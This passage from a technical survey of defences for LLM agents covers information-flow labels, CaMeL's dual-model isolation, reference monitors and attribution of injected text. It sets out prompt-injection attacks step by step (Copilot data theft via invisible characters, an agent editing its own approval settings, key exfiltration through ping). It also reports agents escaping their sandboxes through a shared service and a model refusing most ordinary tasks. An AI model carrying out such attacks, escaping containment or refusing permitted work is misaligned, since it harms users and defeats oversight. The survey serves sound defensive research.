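FIDES recovered part of the loss in every category except travel, where the policies already allowed many tools in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. FIDES did better on travel with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, completing 68% of the tasks.

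Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy exists to prevent this, so a better model can't recover all of the tasks. Paying an emailed invoice is a task of the same kind, and without endorsement, an assistant under these policies would fail at it however capable its model was.

FIDES also doesn't stop every leak, because it tracks data that the agent copies but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant pays early only when cash is plentiful, a supplier can learn something about the forecast from the payment date. Full noninterference would rule out such leaks, but Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive to be practical.

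Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons make labels look worse than they are. Companies rarely let an unprotected agent make payments on its own, and a person usually approves each important action. They argue that a fairer comparison would measure how much an agent can do before it has to ask. Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES. It shows the model the labels and policies, requires it to justify opening a variable, and lets it ask the user for an endorsement.

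With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every important action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human help. Basic label tracking raised this to 35.5%, FIDES to 50.1% and PRUDENTIA to 59.1%. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 over the whole set) and completed nearly as many tasks.

These counts assume that the person approves every legitimate request and refuses every attack. People who see fewer requests may well read them more carefully, but the researchers didn't test this.

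PRUDENTIA did even better on WASP, a set of attacks on agents that browse the web. Attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. However, the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text, whereas an invoice assistant has to depend on what the email says.

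APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues' system, uses a temporary copy of the agent to read the untrusted text. The copy takes on the untrusted label and returns only a value from a fixed set, while the original agent keeps its own label. APPA also works out what label a tool call would produce before allowing it. If it checked only the current label, it would allow a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step, and would detect the secret only after the email had been sent.

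In Kravchenko and colleagues' tests, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. They acknowledge that an attacker who controls the temporary copy can still make it return a false value from the permitted set. If the set is the company's list of suppliers, the attacker can choose which supplier gets paid.

### When privileges drop to those of the author

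David C recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to those of that party. One can write the rule with sets:

privileges after reading = privileges before reading ∩ privileges of the text's author

Once the assistant has read an email, it has only the privileges that its user and the email's author share. A stranger can't spend the company's money, so after reading a stranger's email, the assistant can't either. The user's limits still apply when the author has more privileges. If a junior clerk's assistant reads an email from the finance director, it should not gain the director's payment limit.

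The rule works much like the integrity part of a label, and nobody has to judge the wording of the text. It also makes the order of work matter. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a design that restricts a helper agent's use of its tools only after the agent reads untrusted data. An invoice assistant could likewise make the payments that staff have already approved, then open the day's mail.

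Taken literally, though, the rule is too strict. A stranger has no right to see the supplier register, so an assistant that had read a stranger's invoice couldn't look up whether the account number was correct. Information-flow control permits the lookup and restricts what happens to the result. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a malicious report on a public software project. The agent can still open a private file of passwords, but the software blocks it from posting the contents publicly. This leaves the agent far more useful, provided that the software checks every channel through which data can leave.

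The rule would also hinder the agent from the earlier example, which summarises an issue on GitLab and follows a link to another. If whoever wrote the first issue had no access to the second, the agent would have to stop, even though its user could open both. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that whether a change of task is useful or harmful depends on where the text that prompted it came from and how much it changes the task. A company could apply this through a policy that lets outside text add to what the agent reads for its user but never add a payee or recipient.

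In other cases, the rule is too lenient. If an attacker takes over the finance director's mailbox, the assistant keeps every privilege it shares with the director.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets software check that the holder of a particular key signed a text and that nobody has changed it since. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes authenticating a model's inputs this way, much as companies sign requests between programs. This would help against forged messages, such as the fake user replies in quoted email threads that worked well for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. However, A2AS marks the boundaries between inputs with tags inside the context, so it still relies on the model to follow them.

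A valid signature doesn't make the contents true or safe. An intruder using Acme's mail system, or a dishonest Acme employee, could put a false account number in Acme's signed email. GitHub Next admits to the same limitation. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the software will still label the attacker's comments as approved.

A signature may also cover text by people other than the signer. An encrypted connection to a shopping site proves that the page came from that site, but strangers wrote the product reviews. A single trust label for the whole site would give the reviews the same trust as the shop's own prices.

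Knowing the origin for certain is still useful, because a policy can then grant trust for a limited purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of signed documentation for a programming interface, which might justify a less restrictive label. The company could trust such documentation on how to call the maker's tool, but not on which invoices to pay.

### Four questions to ask of every block

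To label a block, a company has to know who can write it, when the software loads it, what it may direct and what it may reveal. For the invoice assistant, the answers could look like this:

| Block | Who can write it? | When does it load? | What may it direct? | What may it reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Named staff | At the start of every session | All payments | Everything in it, so it should hold no secrets |
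| Request | The clerk, and the author of anything the clerk pastes in | At the start of the task | Payments up to the clerk's limit | Its contents, to the accounts team |
| Tool description | The tool's maker, until the company pins the approved text | Whenever the tool is connected | How to call that tool | Everything in it |
| Supplier's email | Anyone | When the mailbox tool returns it | Nothing, though it supplies details to check | Its contents, to the accounts team and the supplier |
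| Memory note | The model, and the authors of whatever it was reading | Only when a search finds it | Nothing, until someone endorses it | Its contents, to people who may read all its sources |

The second question is easy to overlook, but it determines how long a block restricts the agent. An untrusted note that loads in every session blocks every payment. If the agent has to search for the note instead, it blocks payments only in the tasks that need it.

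Sometimes nobody has answered these questions, often because a developer has just added a new tool. Microsoft's experimental feature treats the results of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. This is convenient but risky, and Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. APPA labels such results as unknown. The agent can use them until a check depends on the missing label. If no registered rule can supply the label, the software blocks the action. Under that default, the invoice assistant would stop at the first payment that relied on the new tool, and someone would have to find out who can write to it.

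## Isolating untrusted inputs and checking actions outside the model

Labels record which data came from outsiders, but they protect nothing until software acts on them. Software can use them to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do, and to check each action the model chooses before the bank receives it. Both measures can limit the damage even when an attack fools a model.

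### One model reads and another decides

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that can add action items from a colleague's email to its owner's to-do list. A stranger could email this assistant an order to delete all the owner's mail. Willison's remedy was to use two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. If the quarantined model follows malicious instructions in an email, it can only return a bad answer.

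The privileged model then has to use that answer without reading it, because the answer may contain an injection too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that uses hidden variables, as FIDES does. Ordinary software stores the answer and fills it in only when a tool runs.

### How CaMeL would pay an invoice

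Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed this pattern into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its privileged model writes a complete program before any other part of the system opens the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the other parts as a quarantined model and an interpreter that runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy at every tool call.

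Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice that Acme sent this morning. A simplified version of the process has four steps.

1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes this program:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Acme", date="today")
invoice = quarantined_model("Extract the amount and account", email)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
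```

2. The interpreter fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns an amount and an account number in a fixed format.
3. The interpreter records that both values came from an outside email. The privileged model sees neither of them.
4. Before the payment, ordinary code consults the company's policy. If the policy accepts account numbers only from the supplier register or the clerk, the interpreter stops here and asks the clerk.

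Suppose the email also contains an order to forward the cash forecast to a stranger. The quarantined model might try to obey, but it has no tools, and the program has no line that sends mail, so the first three steps are enough to stop this attack. But they would let a false account number pass from the email into the payment, and only the policy check in step 4 catches that error.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the protection from the first three steps control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information fix every path the program can take, so an attacker cannot add a step but may still be able to choose between existing paths. For example, if the program pays overdue invoices today and schedules the rest, whoever writes the due date on an invoice decides when it is paid. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach.

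The interpreter also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and others on values that depend on untrusted data without being copied from it. For example, a program could set a variable to "not urgent" and change it only if the email contains a request for quick payment. Otherwise, the variable can keep its trusted label, although its value depends on the email's content. CaMeL also retries failed programs, which can leak information because a failure caused by a policy reveals something about the data.

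### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks in October 2026. They divided the tools among several agents directed by a coordinator. They set no security policies, so the results measure the effect of the separation alone. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with every agent running it. GPT-4.1 had the largest drop, from 36.1% to 0.5%.

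Every attack that still succeeded had passed from one agent to another. In one task, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites, and one site contained an injection. The coordinator never read the injection, but its program copied it along with the feedback into the message instructing the Slack agent. The Slack agent treated that message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the injection and planned accordingly. The mail agent and payment agent described earlier could fail in the same way.

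Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message into an instruction and variables that the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded.

CaMeL also makes models less able to complete ordinary tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of questions about industrial equipment, it reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two-part messages reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the program was fixed before the model had seen any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent that finds a second relevant record can look it up only if its program allowed for that.

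CaMeL reduces task completion much more with small models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it with 15 open models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against a single model. But agents using CaMeL completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% for unprotected agents, and used more than three times as many tokens. Many of the small models could not reliably write a program that ran, and one failed to do so in 68% of attempts.

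CaMeL also holds up well when attackers adapt, because rewording an injection helps little when the model that chooses the actions never reads it. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote each injection several times, knowing only which versions had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a detector, from zero with fixed attacks to 28.0%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models.

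### Simpler designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and designing them so that untrusted input, once read, cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker may still do |
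|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Every request the developer did not foresee | Little, since the model reads no outside content |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Steps whose need becomes clear only later | Change what goes into the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines | Tasks that do not divide into separate documents | Get its own document misjudged |
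| Dual model | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged one acts on variables | Plans that depend on what the text says | Falsify the extracted value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | The same, and it needs a model that programs well | Falsify values and steer branches |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Answers that fit the details of the user's question | Distort the first step, such as a database query |

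Map-reduce would suit the invoice assistant if the company wanted it to find this month's invoices in a folder and send them to the accounts team. A model would read each file separately and return only yes or no, and another step would email the files marked yes. A malicious file could be marked yes, but its author could have achieved the same by sending a convincing invoice. The file could not affect how the assistant treats any other file.

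A fixed plan protects less than it seems to if its tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has committed to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

Even the dual-model pattern can leak private data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to answer a stranger's email with information from recent correspondence. The quarantined model has to read both to write the reply, and an injection in the stranger's email could make it hide private details in the reply as invisible characters. The privileged model would then send the reply as planned, without having read it. To prevent this, something has to check the outgoing message and its recipient.

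### A reference monitor

Bhattarai and Vu base their design on a reference monitor, a component that checks every protected action against a policy before the action runs. The concept comes from a 1972 study that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the monitor should treat the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, which may request anything but gets only what the rules permit. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, a requirement known as complete mediation, and the agent must be unable to alter the monitor or its policy.

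Bhattarai and Vu replace free-form tool calls with a finite list of actions, each with typed arguments. For the invoice assistant, the list might be:

```
ReadInvoice(email_id)
LookUpSupplier(name)
Pay(supplier_id, amount, purchase_order)
AskClerk(question)
```

The model proposes one of these actions. Ordinary code then allows or denies it based on who the user is and where the labels allow the data to be sent. If the code allows the action, a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a request to the bank. `Pay` takes a supplier's number in the company register instead of an account number, so the model cannot propose a payment to an unknown account.

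Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that, in this design, no model output can cause an action that is missing from the list or denied by the policy, provided the authorisation code is deterministic, correct and impossible to bypass. This follows almost directly from the assumptions about the code, and the hard part is satisfying them. They also propose targets, such as blocking less than 5% of legitimate actions and adding less than 50 milliseconds to a typical decision, but report no measurements.

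Complete mediation is difficult when an agent works through a screen, because a policy about mouse clicks cannot distinguish a click that pays a bill from one that opens a menu. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that checks the web requests the clicks produce. The monitor receives the same request to a payment page however the agent moved the mouse, so the policy can refer to payments directly.

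Under the principle of least privilege, a component gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent's permissions have to cover the arguments it passes to tools as well as the tools themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. An injection hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them into the address it was testing. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

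A sandbox enforces such limits from outside the agent by restricting which files it can open and which computers it can contact. The invoice assistant's sandbox could allow connections to the mail server, the supplier register and the payment adapter, and block everything else. The bank password would stay in the adapter, where the model could not read or leak it. The agent must also be unable to change the sandbox's settings. In one attack on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, an injection made the agent edit its own settings file and add malicious commands to the list of those that ran without approval.

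### Three abilities that are dangerous together

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to take in untrusted input, have access to private data and be able to act externally. Bhattarai and Vu call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and confidential files but cannot send anything cannot deliver the files to a stranger, though it may still produce a misleading answer.

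Meta turned this into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, covered in Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025). Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a job requires all three, the agent should not do it without supervision, such as a person's approval.

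The invoice assistant has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it needs supervision. Alternatively, the company could split the work between two agents. One would read the email and return a supplier number, an amount and an order number, and the other would make the payment without seeing the email. This division works only if the three values cannot contain instructions. If the first agent can send the second a free-form message, the two together still have all three properties.

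Meta's rule is quick to apply and requires no knowledge of how a model works, but it counts abilities and does not measure how much harm they can do. An agent with no private data could still cause damage if a stranger's comment led it to delete a public website. That agent breaks the rule only if someone classes the website as a sensitive system. Bhattarai and Vu suggest a finer rule for data, under which the monitor denies access to confidential files after an untrusted input until the user confirms the step.

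### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven published attacks on commercial agents and agent tools and identifies which established security principles each one violated. Its summary gives these totals, counting some attacks under several principles.

| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | An injection made Devin, a coding agent, put its whole file system on the public internet |
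| Least privilege | 6 | Claude Code could run `ping` with any address |
| Complete mediation | 3 | DeepSeek's chatbot decoded a script from an uploaded file, and the user's browser ran it |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | Amp could edit its own settings |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | A trick first used on people led an agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal |

The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Johann Rehberger published in 2024, violated the first three of these principles. Copilot answers questions about a user's emails and documents. The attack had five steps:

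1. The attacker sent the user a message that contained hidden instructions.
2. The user asked Copilot about the message, for example to get a summary, and this put the instructions into the model's context.
3. Copilot followed them and searched for other private material, such as the user's emails.
4. It encoded what it found by "ASCII smuggling", which uses characters that do not appear on screen, and placed the result inside a harmless-looking link in its answer.
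5. The user clicked the link, and the request sent the hidden text to the attacker's server.

Copilot never had to contact the attacker because the user's click did, so limiting the agent's own connections would not have prevented the theft. Two simple checks could have stopped it earlier. Summarising one message doesn't require searching the others, so a policy based on the request could have denied step 3. In step 4, ordinary code could have removed invisible characters from the link or blocked links to unfamiliar sites. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends checking the output and asking the user before the agent opens sensitive data. It concedes that nobody can list every safe web address, so checks on links will remain incomplete.

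CaMeL would have blocked the attack at step 3. Its privileged model would have written a program that fetched one message and had the quarantined model summarise it. The summary could still have contained a malicious link, but that link could have included only information from the attacker's message and the request.

The eleven cases illustrate the principles well but are weak evidence of how often each one fails in practice. Rehberger, a co-author of the paper, published ten of them. The classification is also partly a matter of judgement. The detailed description of SpAIware, the attack on ChatGPT's memory, lists a violation of least privilege that the summary leaves out. Since all eleven attacks violated secure information flow, that category does little to distinguish them. The more useful finding is that many of the mistakes were ordinary ones, such as letting a program edit its own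 permissions, which security engineers knew to avoid long before language models.

### Turning a request into a policy

A reference monitor can only enforce a policy that someone has written, but users state what they want in a sentence or two. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who tells a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, but by now the agent has read text that strangers may have written. Clearing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

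In some systems, the agent's own model writes the policy. Xu and colleagues tested three such systems, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, alongside CaMeL. They also tested their own system, CapLite, which uses fixed rules instead. The table gives averages over the 15 open models.

| Defence | What the model writes | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
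| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 40.1% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A plan and limits on arguments | 35.7% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, but no policy | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

Progent's policies were too loose, letting attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, and also too strict, reducing the share of ordinary tasks completed by more than 15 percentage points. Within two model families, the attack success rate rose with model size, both under Progent and for unprotected agents. A model's mistake that affects what the software allows leads to a successful attack, whereas a mistake in one of CaMeL's programs usually just makes the task fail.

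CapLite derives its policy from the tools' names and descriptions. It classifies a tool as reading if the name starts with a verb such as "get", and as writing if it starts with one such as "send" or "pay". The planner commits to its writing actions before the agent reads any outside text. Code permits each action only if every recipient, amount, account or similar value appears in the user's request or the user has confirmed it. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and an attacker cannot bypass the rule by rewording an email.

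CapLite's rule does not suit the clerk, whose request to pay this morning's invoice contains neither an amount nor an account number. CapLite would stop and ask for them, which is safe but means the clerk has to read the invoice. Ma and colleagues use "param-open" for requests like this, which specify an action but leave its details to outside text. Requests that leave even the action open, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, are the riskiest. Fixed attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time on such requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds.

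No general method can guarantee that a policy matches what a user meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says the policy and the request should agree on every decision the agent could face, but concludes that nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous. It suggests restricting the language of policies and defining terms such as "sensitive" in advance. This problem is much more serious for a general assistant than for one that pays a company's invoices. The company already has written rules about who may approve a payment and up to what sum, and an engineer can turn them into code once. If a rule later proves too generous, the engineer can safely tighten the policy step by step, because removing a permission cannot allow anything the monitor previously blocked.

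### People who approve without reading

Asking a person to approve each important action avoids the need for a perfect policy, but only if the person reads the requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, but they don't measure how often this happens. Suppose the invoice assistant handles 1,000 invoices a month and asks for approval three times for each. At 30 seconds per request, careful reading would take 25 hours a month, and nearly all the requests would be harmless, so the reviewer would have little reason to keep reading them.

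Some approval requests are also hard to judge, even for an attentive reader. Someone who is not a programmer may not be able to tell whether a command is safe, and nobody can see private data hidden in invisible characters. An email is harder to review when a phone reads it aloud than when it is on a screen. People can also turn the requests off. An attack on the code editor Cursor used a malicious ticket in Jira, a task tracker, to steal passwords and keys. It worked only if the developer had disabled approval for that tool or let Cursor run commands automatically.

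The best remedy is to ask for approval less often and about something the person can verify. If only new or changed bank accounts need approval, the company might have 20 cases a month instead of 3,000. At five minutes each, including a call to the supplier, they would take less than two hours a month. As with approvals of memories, the person should see the actual account number and its source, not a model's description of the payment.

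### Lost tasks and better models

How many tasks a defence loses depends heavily on its design. A company could reasonably object to losing a fifth of its tasks, but in Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent and ROPE reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points, and attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time on any of the three kinds of request. ROPE, which some of the same researchers built, allows a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. An 11% attack success rate is far too high for large payments, so CaMeL's greater loss of tasks might be acceptable there.

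Better models might also make isolation unnecessary. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested 949 attacks on GPT-5.5, and none worked even without CaMeL, so isolation could only reduce the number of tasks completed. They warn that this does not show the model is immune, because the attacks were a fixed set. Familiarity with the benchmark may also distort the results. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it associated AgentDojo's simulated office with attacks. Even a better model cannot tell from an ambiguous request what its user would have permitted, but a policy can settle the most important cases in advance.

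Isolating untrusted inputs with CaMeL reduced task completion less for the strongest models, probably because they write better programs and foresee more of what a task will require. Isolation that a company adopts now may therefore prevent fewer tasks from being completed as models improve, even if the risk from injections also falls.

Others worry that capable agents will break out of whatever contains them. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, as described earlier. Their sandboxes blocked direct internet connections but let them use a shared service for downloading software packages. That service became a confused deputy because it could make internet requests on the agents' behalf, and the agents could also leave data on it for one another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this was a failure of complete mediation and does not show that containment is hopeless. That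 is fair, but the mistake was easy to make, since engineers need shared services, which have many features. Containing a payment assistant with four permitted actions is much easier than containing a thousand coding agents that need to install software.

### What isolation does not stop

Isolation limits what an agent can do, but an attacker can still affect what its user believes. If an email tricks the quarantined model into reporting that Acme has delivered everything, the clerk may read the summary and release the payment by hand. No monitor would flag this, because the agent only answered a question. Xu and colleagues left 20 of the 949 attack scenarios out of their success rates because those attacks aimed to add a sentence to the agent's final answer, which CapLite does not defend against.

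An attacker can also put false data into a permitted action. If a user asks the model to send today's schedule to the boss, a malicious calendar entry can rewrite the message but not change the recipient. An invoice with an inflated amount may also pass the monitor unless the monitor's policy includes the purchase order check described earlier.

Suppose Acme itself sends an invoice for goods that never arrived, with its real account number and a valid order number. The privileged model plans the payment correctly, the quarantined model extracts the right figures, and the monitor allows the payment. To catch this, the company would need a delivery record, or a clerk who knows the goods never came.

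## Auditing what a model read and what it caused

Suppose an invoice assistant without these checks paid £1,900 to a fraudster in April, and the company finds out in June. The payment log shows the time, the account, the amount and the clerk who made the request, just as it would for a genuine payment. The day before, the same model may have received a request with the same wording and paid the right account. A single email or retrieved paragraph can cause that difference, and a log of actions doesn't include that text.

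*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured how much the inputs help in finding the cause of a failure. A language model had to identify which agent, and which step, had made a team of agents fail. With full records, it named the right agent 62% of the time and the right step 28% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, those rates were 51% and 16%.

Reading even a full record rarely reveals the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which the best automated method found the decisive step 14.2% of the time. A full record is more useful for rerunning the decision with one thing changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should have evidence from such a rerun.

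### What the record has to contain

To rerun the April payment, the company needs the following for every model call.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact context | Software may have shortened or summarised the conversation, so the clerk's screen can differ from what the model read |
| The origin, role and hash of each block | They show where the text came from and whether anyone has changed it since |
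| Versions of the model, system prompt, tool descriptions and policy | Any of them may have changed between April and June |
| Sampling settings, and the random seed if there is one | The same context can lead to different actions |
| Tool calls and their full results | A rerun can reuse the old results and does not have to contact the bank again |
| Approvals, with the text the person saw | They help separate a model's mistake from a person's |

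A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so the company can check whether the logged email matches the mail server's copy. Nobody can rebuild an email from its hash, so the company also has to store the text.

Storing every context takes little space. If the assistant handles 1,000 invoices a month with ten model calls each, and every context has 2,820 tokens, the contexts total about 28 million tokens a month, or roughly 110 megabytes of text. Most of that is the same system prompt and tool descriptions repeated, which the software can store once and refer to by hash.

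The record must include each block's role because a role can change how a model treats the same words. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Chen and others moved identical false claims between a model's own reasoning and the user, tool and memory roles. This changed the models' rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

A snapshot can omit state that affects the rest of a run, even when all the copies restored from it agree. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated agent environment at 24 points and continued from the saved copies. The copies had identical hashes and agreed with one another every time. But when tools failed at random 5% of the time, the copies diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points, and when tools failed 20% of the time, they diverged at 20 of the 24 points. The snapshots did not include the position in the random number stream that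 determined which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

That experiment shows that an investigator should compare a rerun with the original run, since two reruns can agree and both be wrong. It does not show how often such gaps would mislead an investigator, because no language model took part and the final result of the task never changed.

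Models on a provider's servers add randomness that the company cannot record. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that their outputs can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always pick the most probable token. This happens because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects rounding in the model's calculations. Investigators must therefore rerun a decision many times and estimate how often the model takes the action.

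### Tracing the payment to a block

The quickest test is to search the recorded context for the fraudster's account number. If the number appears only in the email, it came from the email. The search does not show why the model used that number instead of the one on file, and it does not help if an attacker influenced the decision without supplying a value.

Leave-one-out is a more general test. It measures influence as defined earlier, by rerunning the model without one block. Suppose the reruns give these illustrative figures for paying the changed account:

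- with the full context: 0.90
- without the email: 0.02
- without the memory note: 0.88

The email's influence is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, and the note's is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. With 100 reruns per version, 0.90 and 0.88 each have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the note's measured influence may be noise.

Removing the whole email also removes the invoice, so the assistant has nothing left to pay. A more precise test is to restore Acme's real account number, or delete the sentence that announces new bank details, and leave the rest of the email unchanged. If the memory note is the cause, the investigator has to repeat the work for the session in which the model wrote the note.

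### When two blocks are each sufficient

Leave-one-out fails when either of two blocks would have been enough. Suppose the fraudster's number had also reached the memory note the week before:

| Blocks in the context | Probability of paying the changed account |
|---|---|
| Email and note | 0.90 |
| Email only | 0.88 |
| Note only | 0.89 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

Removing only the email lowers the probability by 0.01, and removing only the note lowers it by 0.02. Both blocks look harmless, although together they raised the probability by 0.88.

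The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, solves this by adding the blocks in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Here there are two orders:

email = ½ (0.88 − 0.02) + ½ (0.90 − 0.89) = 0.435

note = ½ (0.89 − 0.02) + ½ (0.90 − 0.88) = 0.445

The two values add up to 0.88, as they should. The number of combinations doubles with each extra block. Five blocks have 32 combinations and 200 blocks have more than 10^60, so researchers sample a few orders at random.

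### Faster methods and how they compare

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by searching in groups. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it splits them into ten groups of 20 and scores each group. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, halves them and scores again, until each remaining group is a single passage, which takes about six rounds.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measures a passage's influence on an answer using the model's attention weights, which show how strongly each token in the context feeds into each token of the answer. Most of a passage's weights are noise, so AttnTrace averages only the five largest. Passages that push towards the same answer also share the attention between them, which makes each look less influential. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of passages, so that such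 passages appear together less often.

They compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B in two tests. In one, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into contexts of about 11,000 words. In the other, they used PoisonedRAG, the attack described earlier, which plants five false texts for each question. Each method had to name five passages, and precision is the share of those five that were malicious.

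| Method | Instructions: precision | Seconds | False answers: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 | 27% | 27 |
| Each passage on its own | 94% | 4 | 77% | 2 |
| Shapley, sampled | 68% | 456 | 75% | 146 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 | 80% | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 | 95% | 8 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 22% | 2 | 68% | 1 |

Leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, did badly because the tests contained several passages that could each cause the output alone. Giving the model one passage at a time was as precise as TracLLM on injected instructions and about a hundred times faster, but it can miss passages that do harm only in combination. AttnTrace and TracLLM found most of these.

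AttnTrace needs access to attention weights, which companies with closed models do not provide. For those models, it can use the attention weights of Llama 3.1 8B as it reads the same context and answer. Removing the five passages AttnTrace identified this way reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. In another test, GPT-4o mini had recommended accepting a research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace searched 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage containing the instruction first.

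The researchers also attacked their own method. They optimised malicious texts to control the answer while attracting little attention, but AttnTrace still identified the text in every successful attack. Splitting an instruction into four scattered pieces was more effective against AttnTrace, which found 77% to 87% of the malicious passages with five guesses, depending on the dataset. These results are encouraging, but independent attackers might do better, as they did against most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

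*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the exact words of an injection. The method cuts a text where its meaning shifts, uses a detector to find pieces that contain injected instructions, and then checks the pieces that follow for data that doesn't fit the rest. The paper reports accurate results against eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade the method. However, when Wang, Geng and colleagues tested it on long contexts, about 93% of the tokens it marked were harmless. The method also checks for injected data only after it finds an injected instruction, so it would miss a false account number in an otherwise ordinary invoice.

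### Finding the step where the run went wrong

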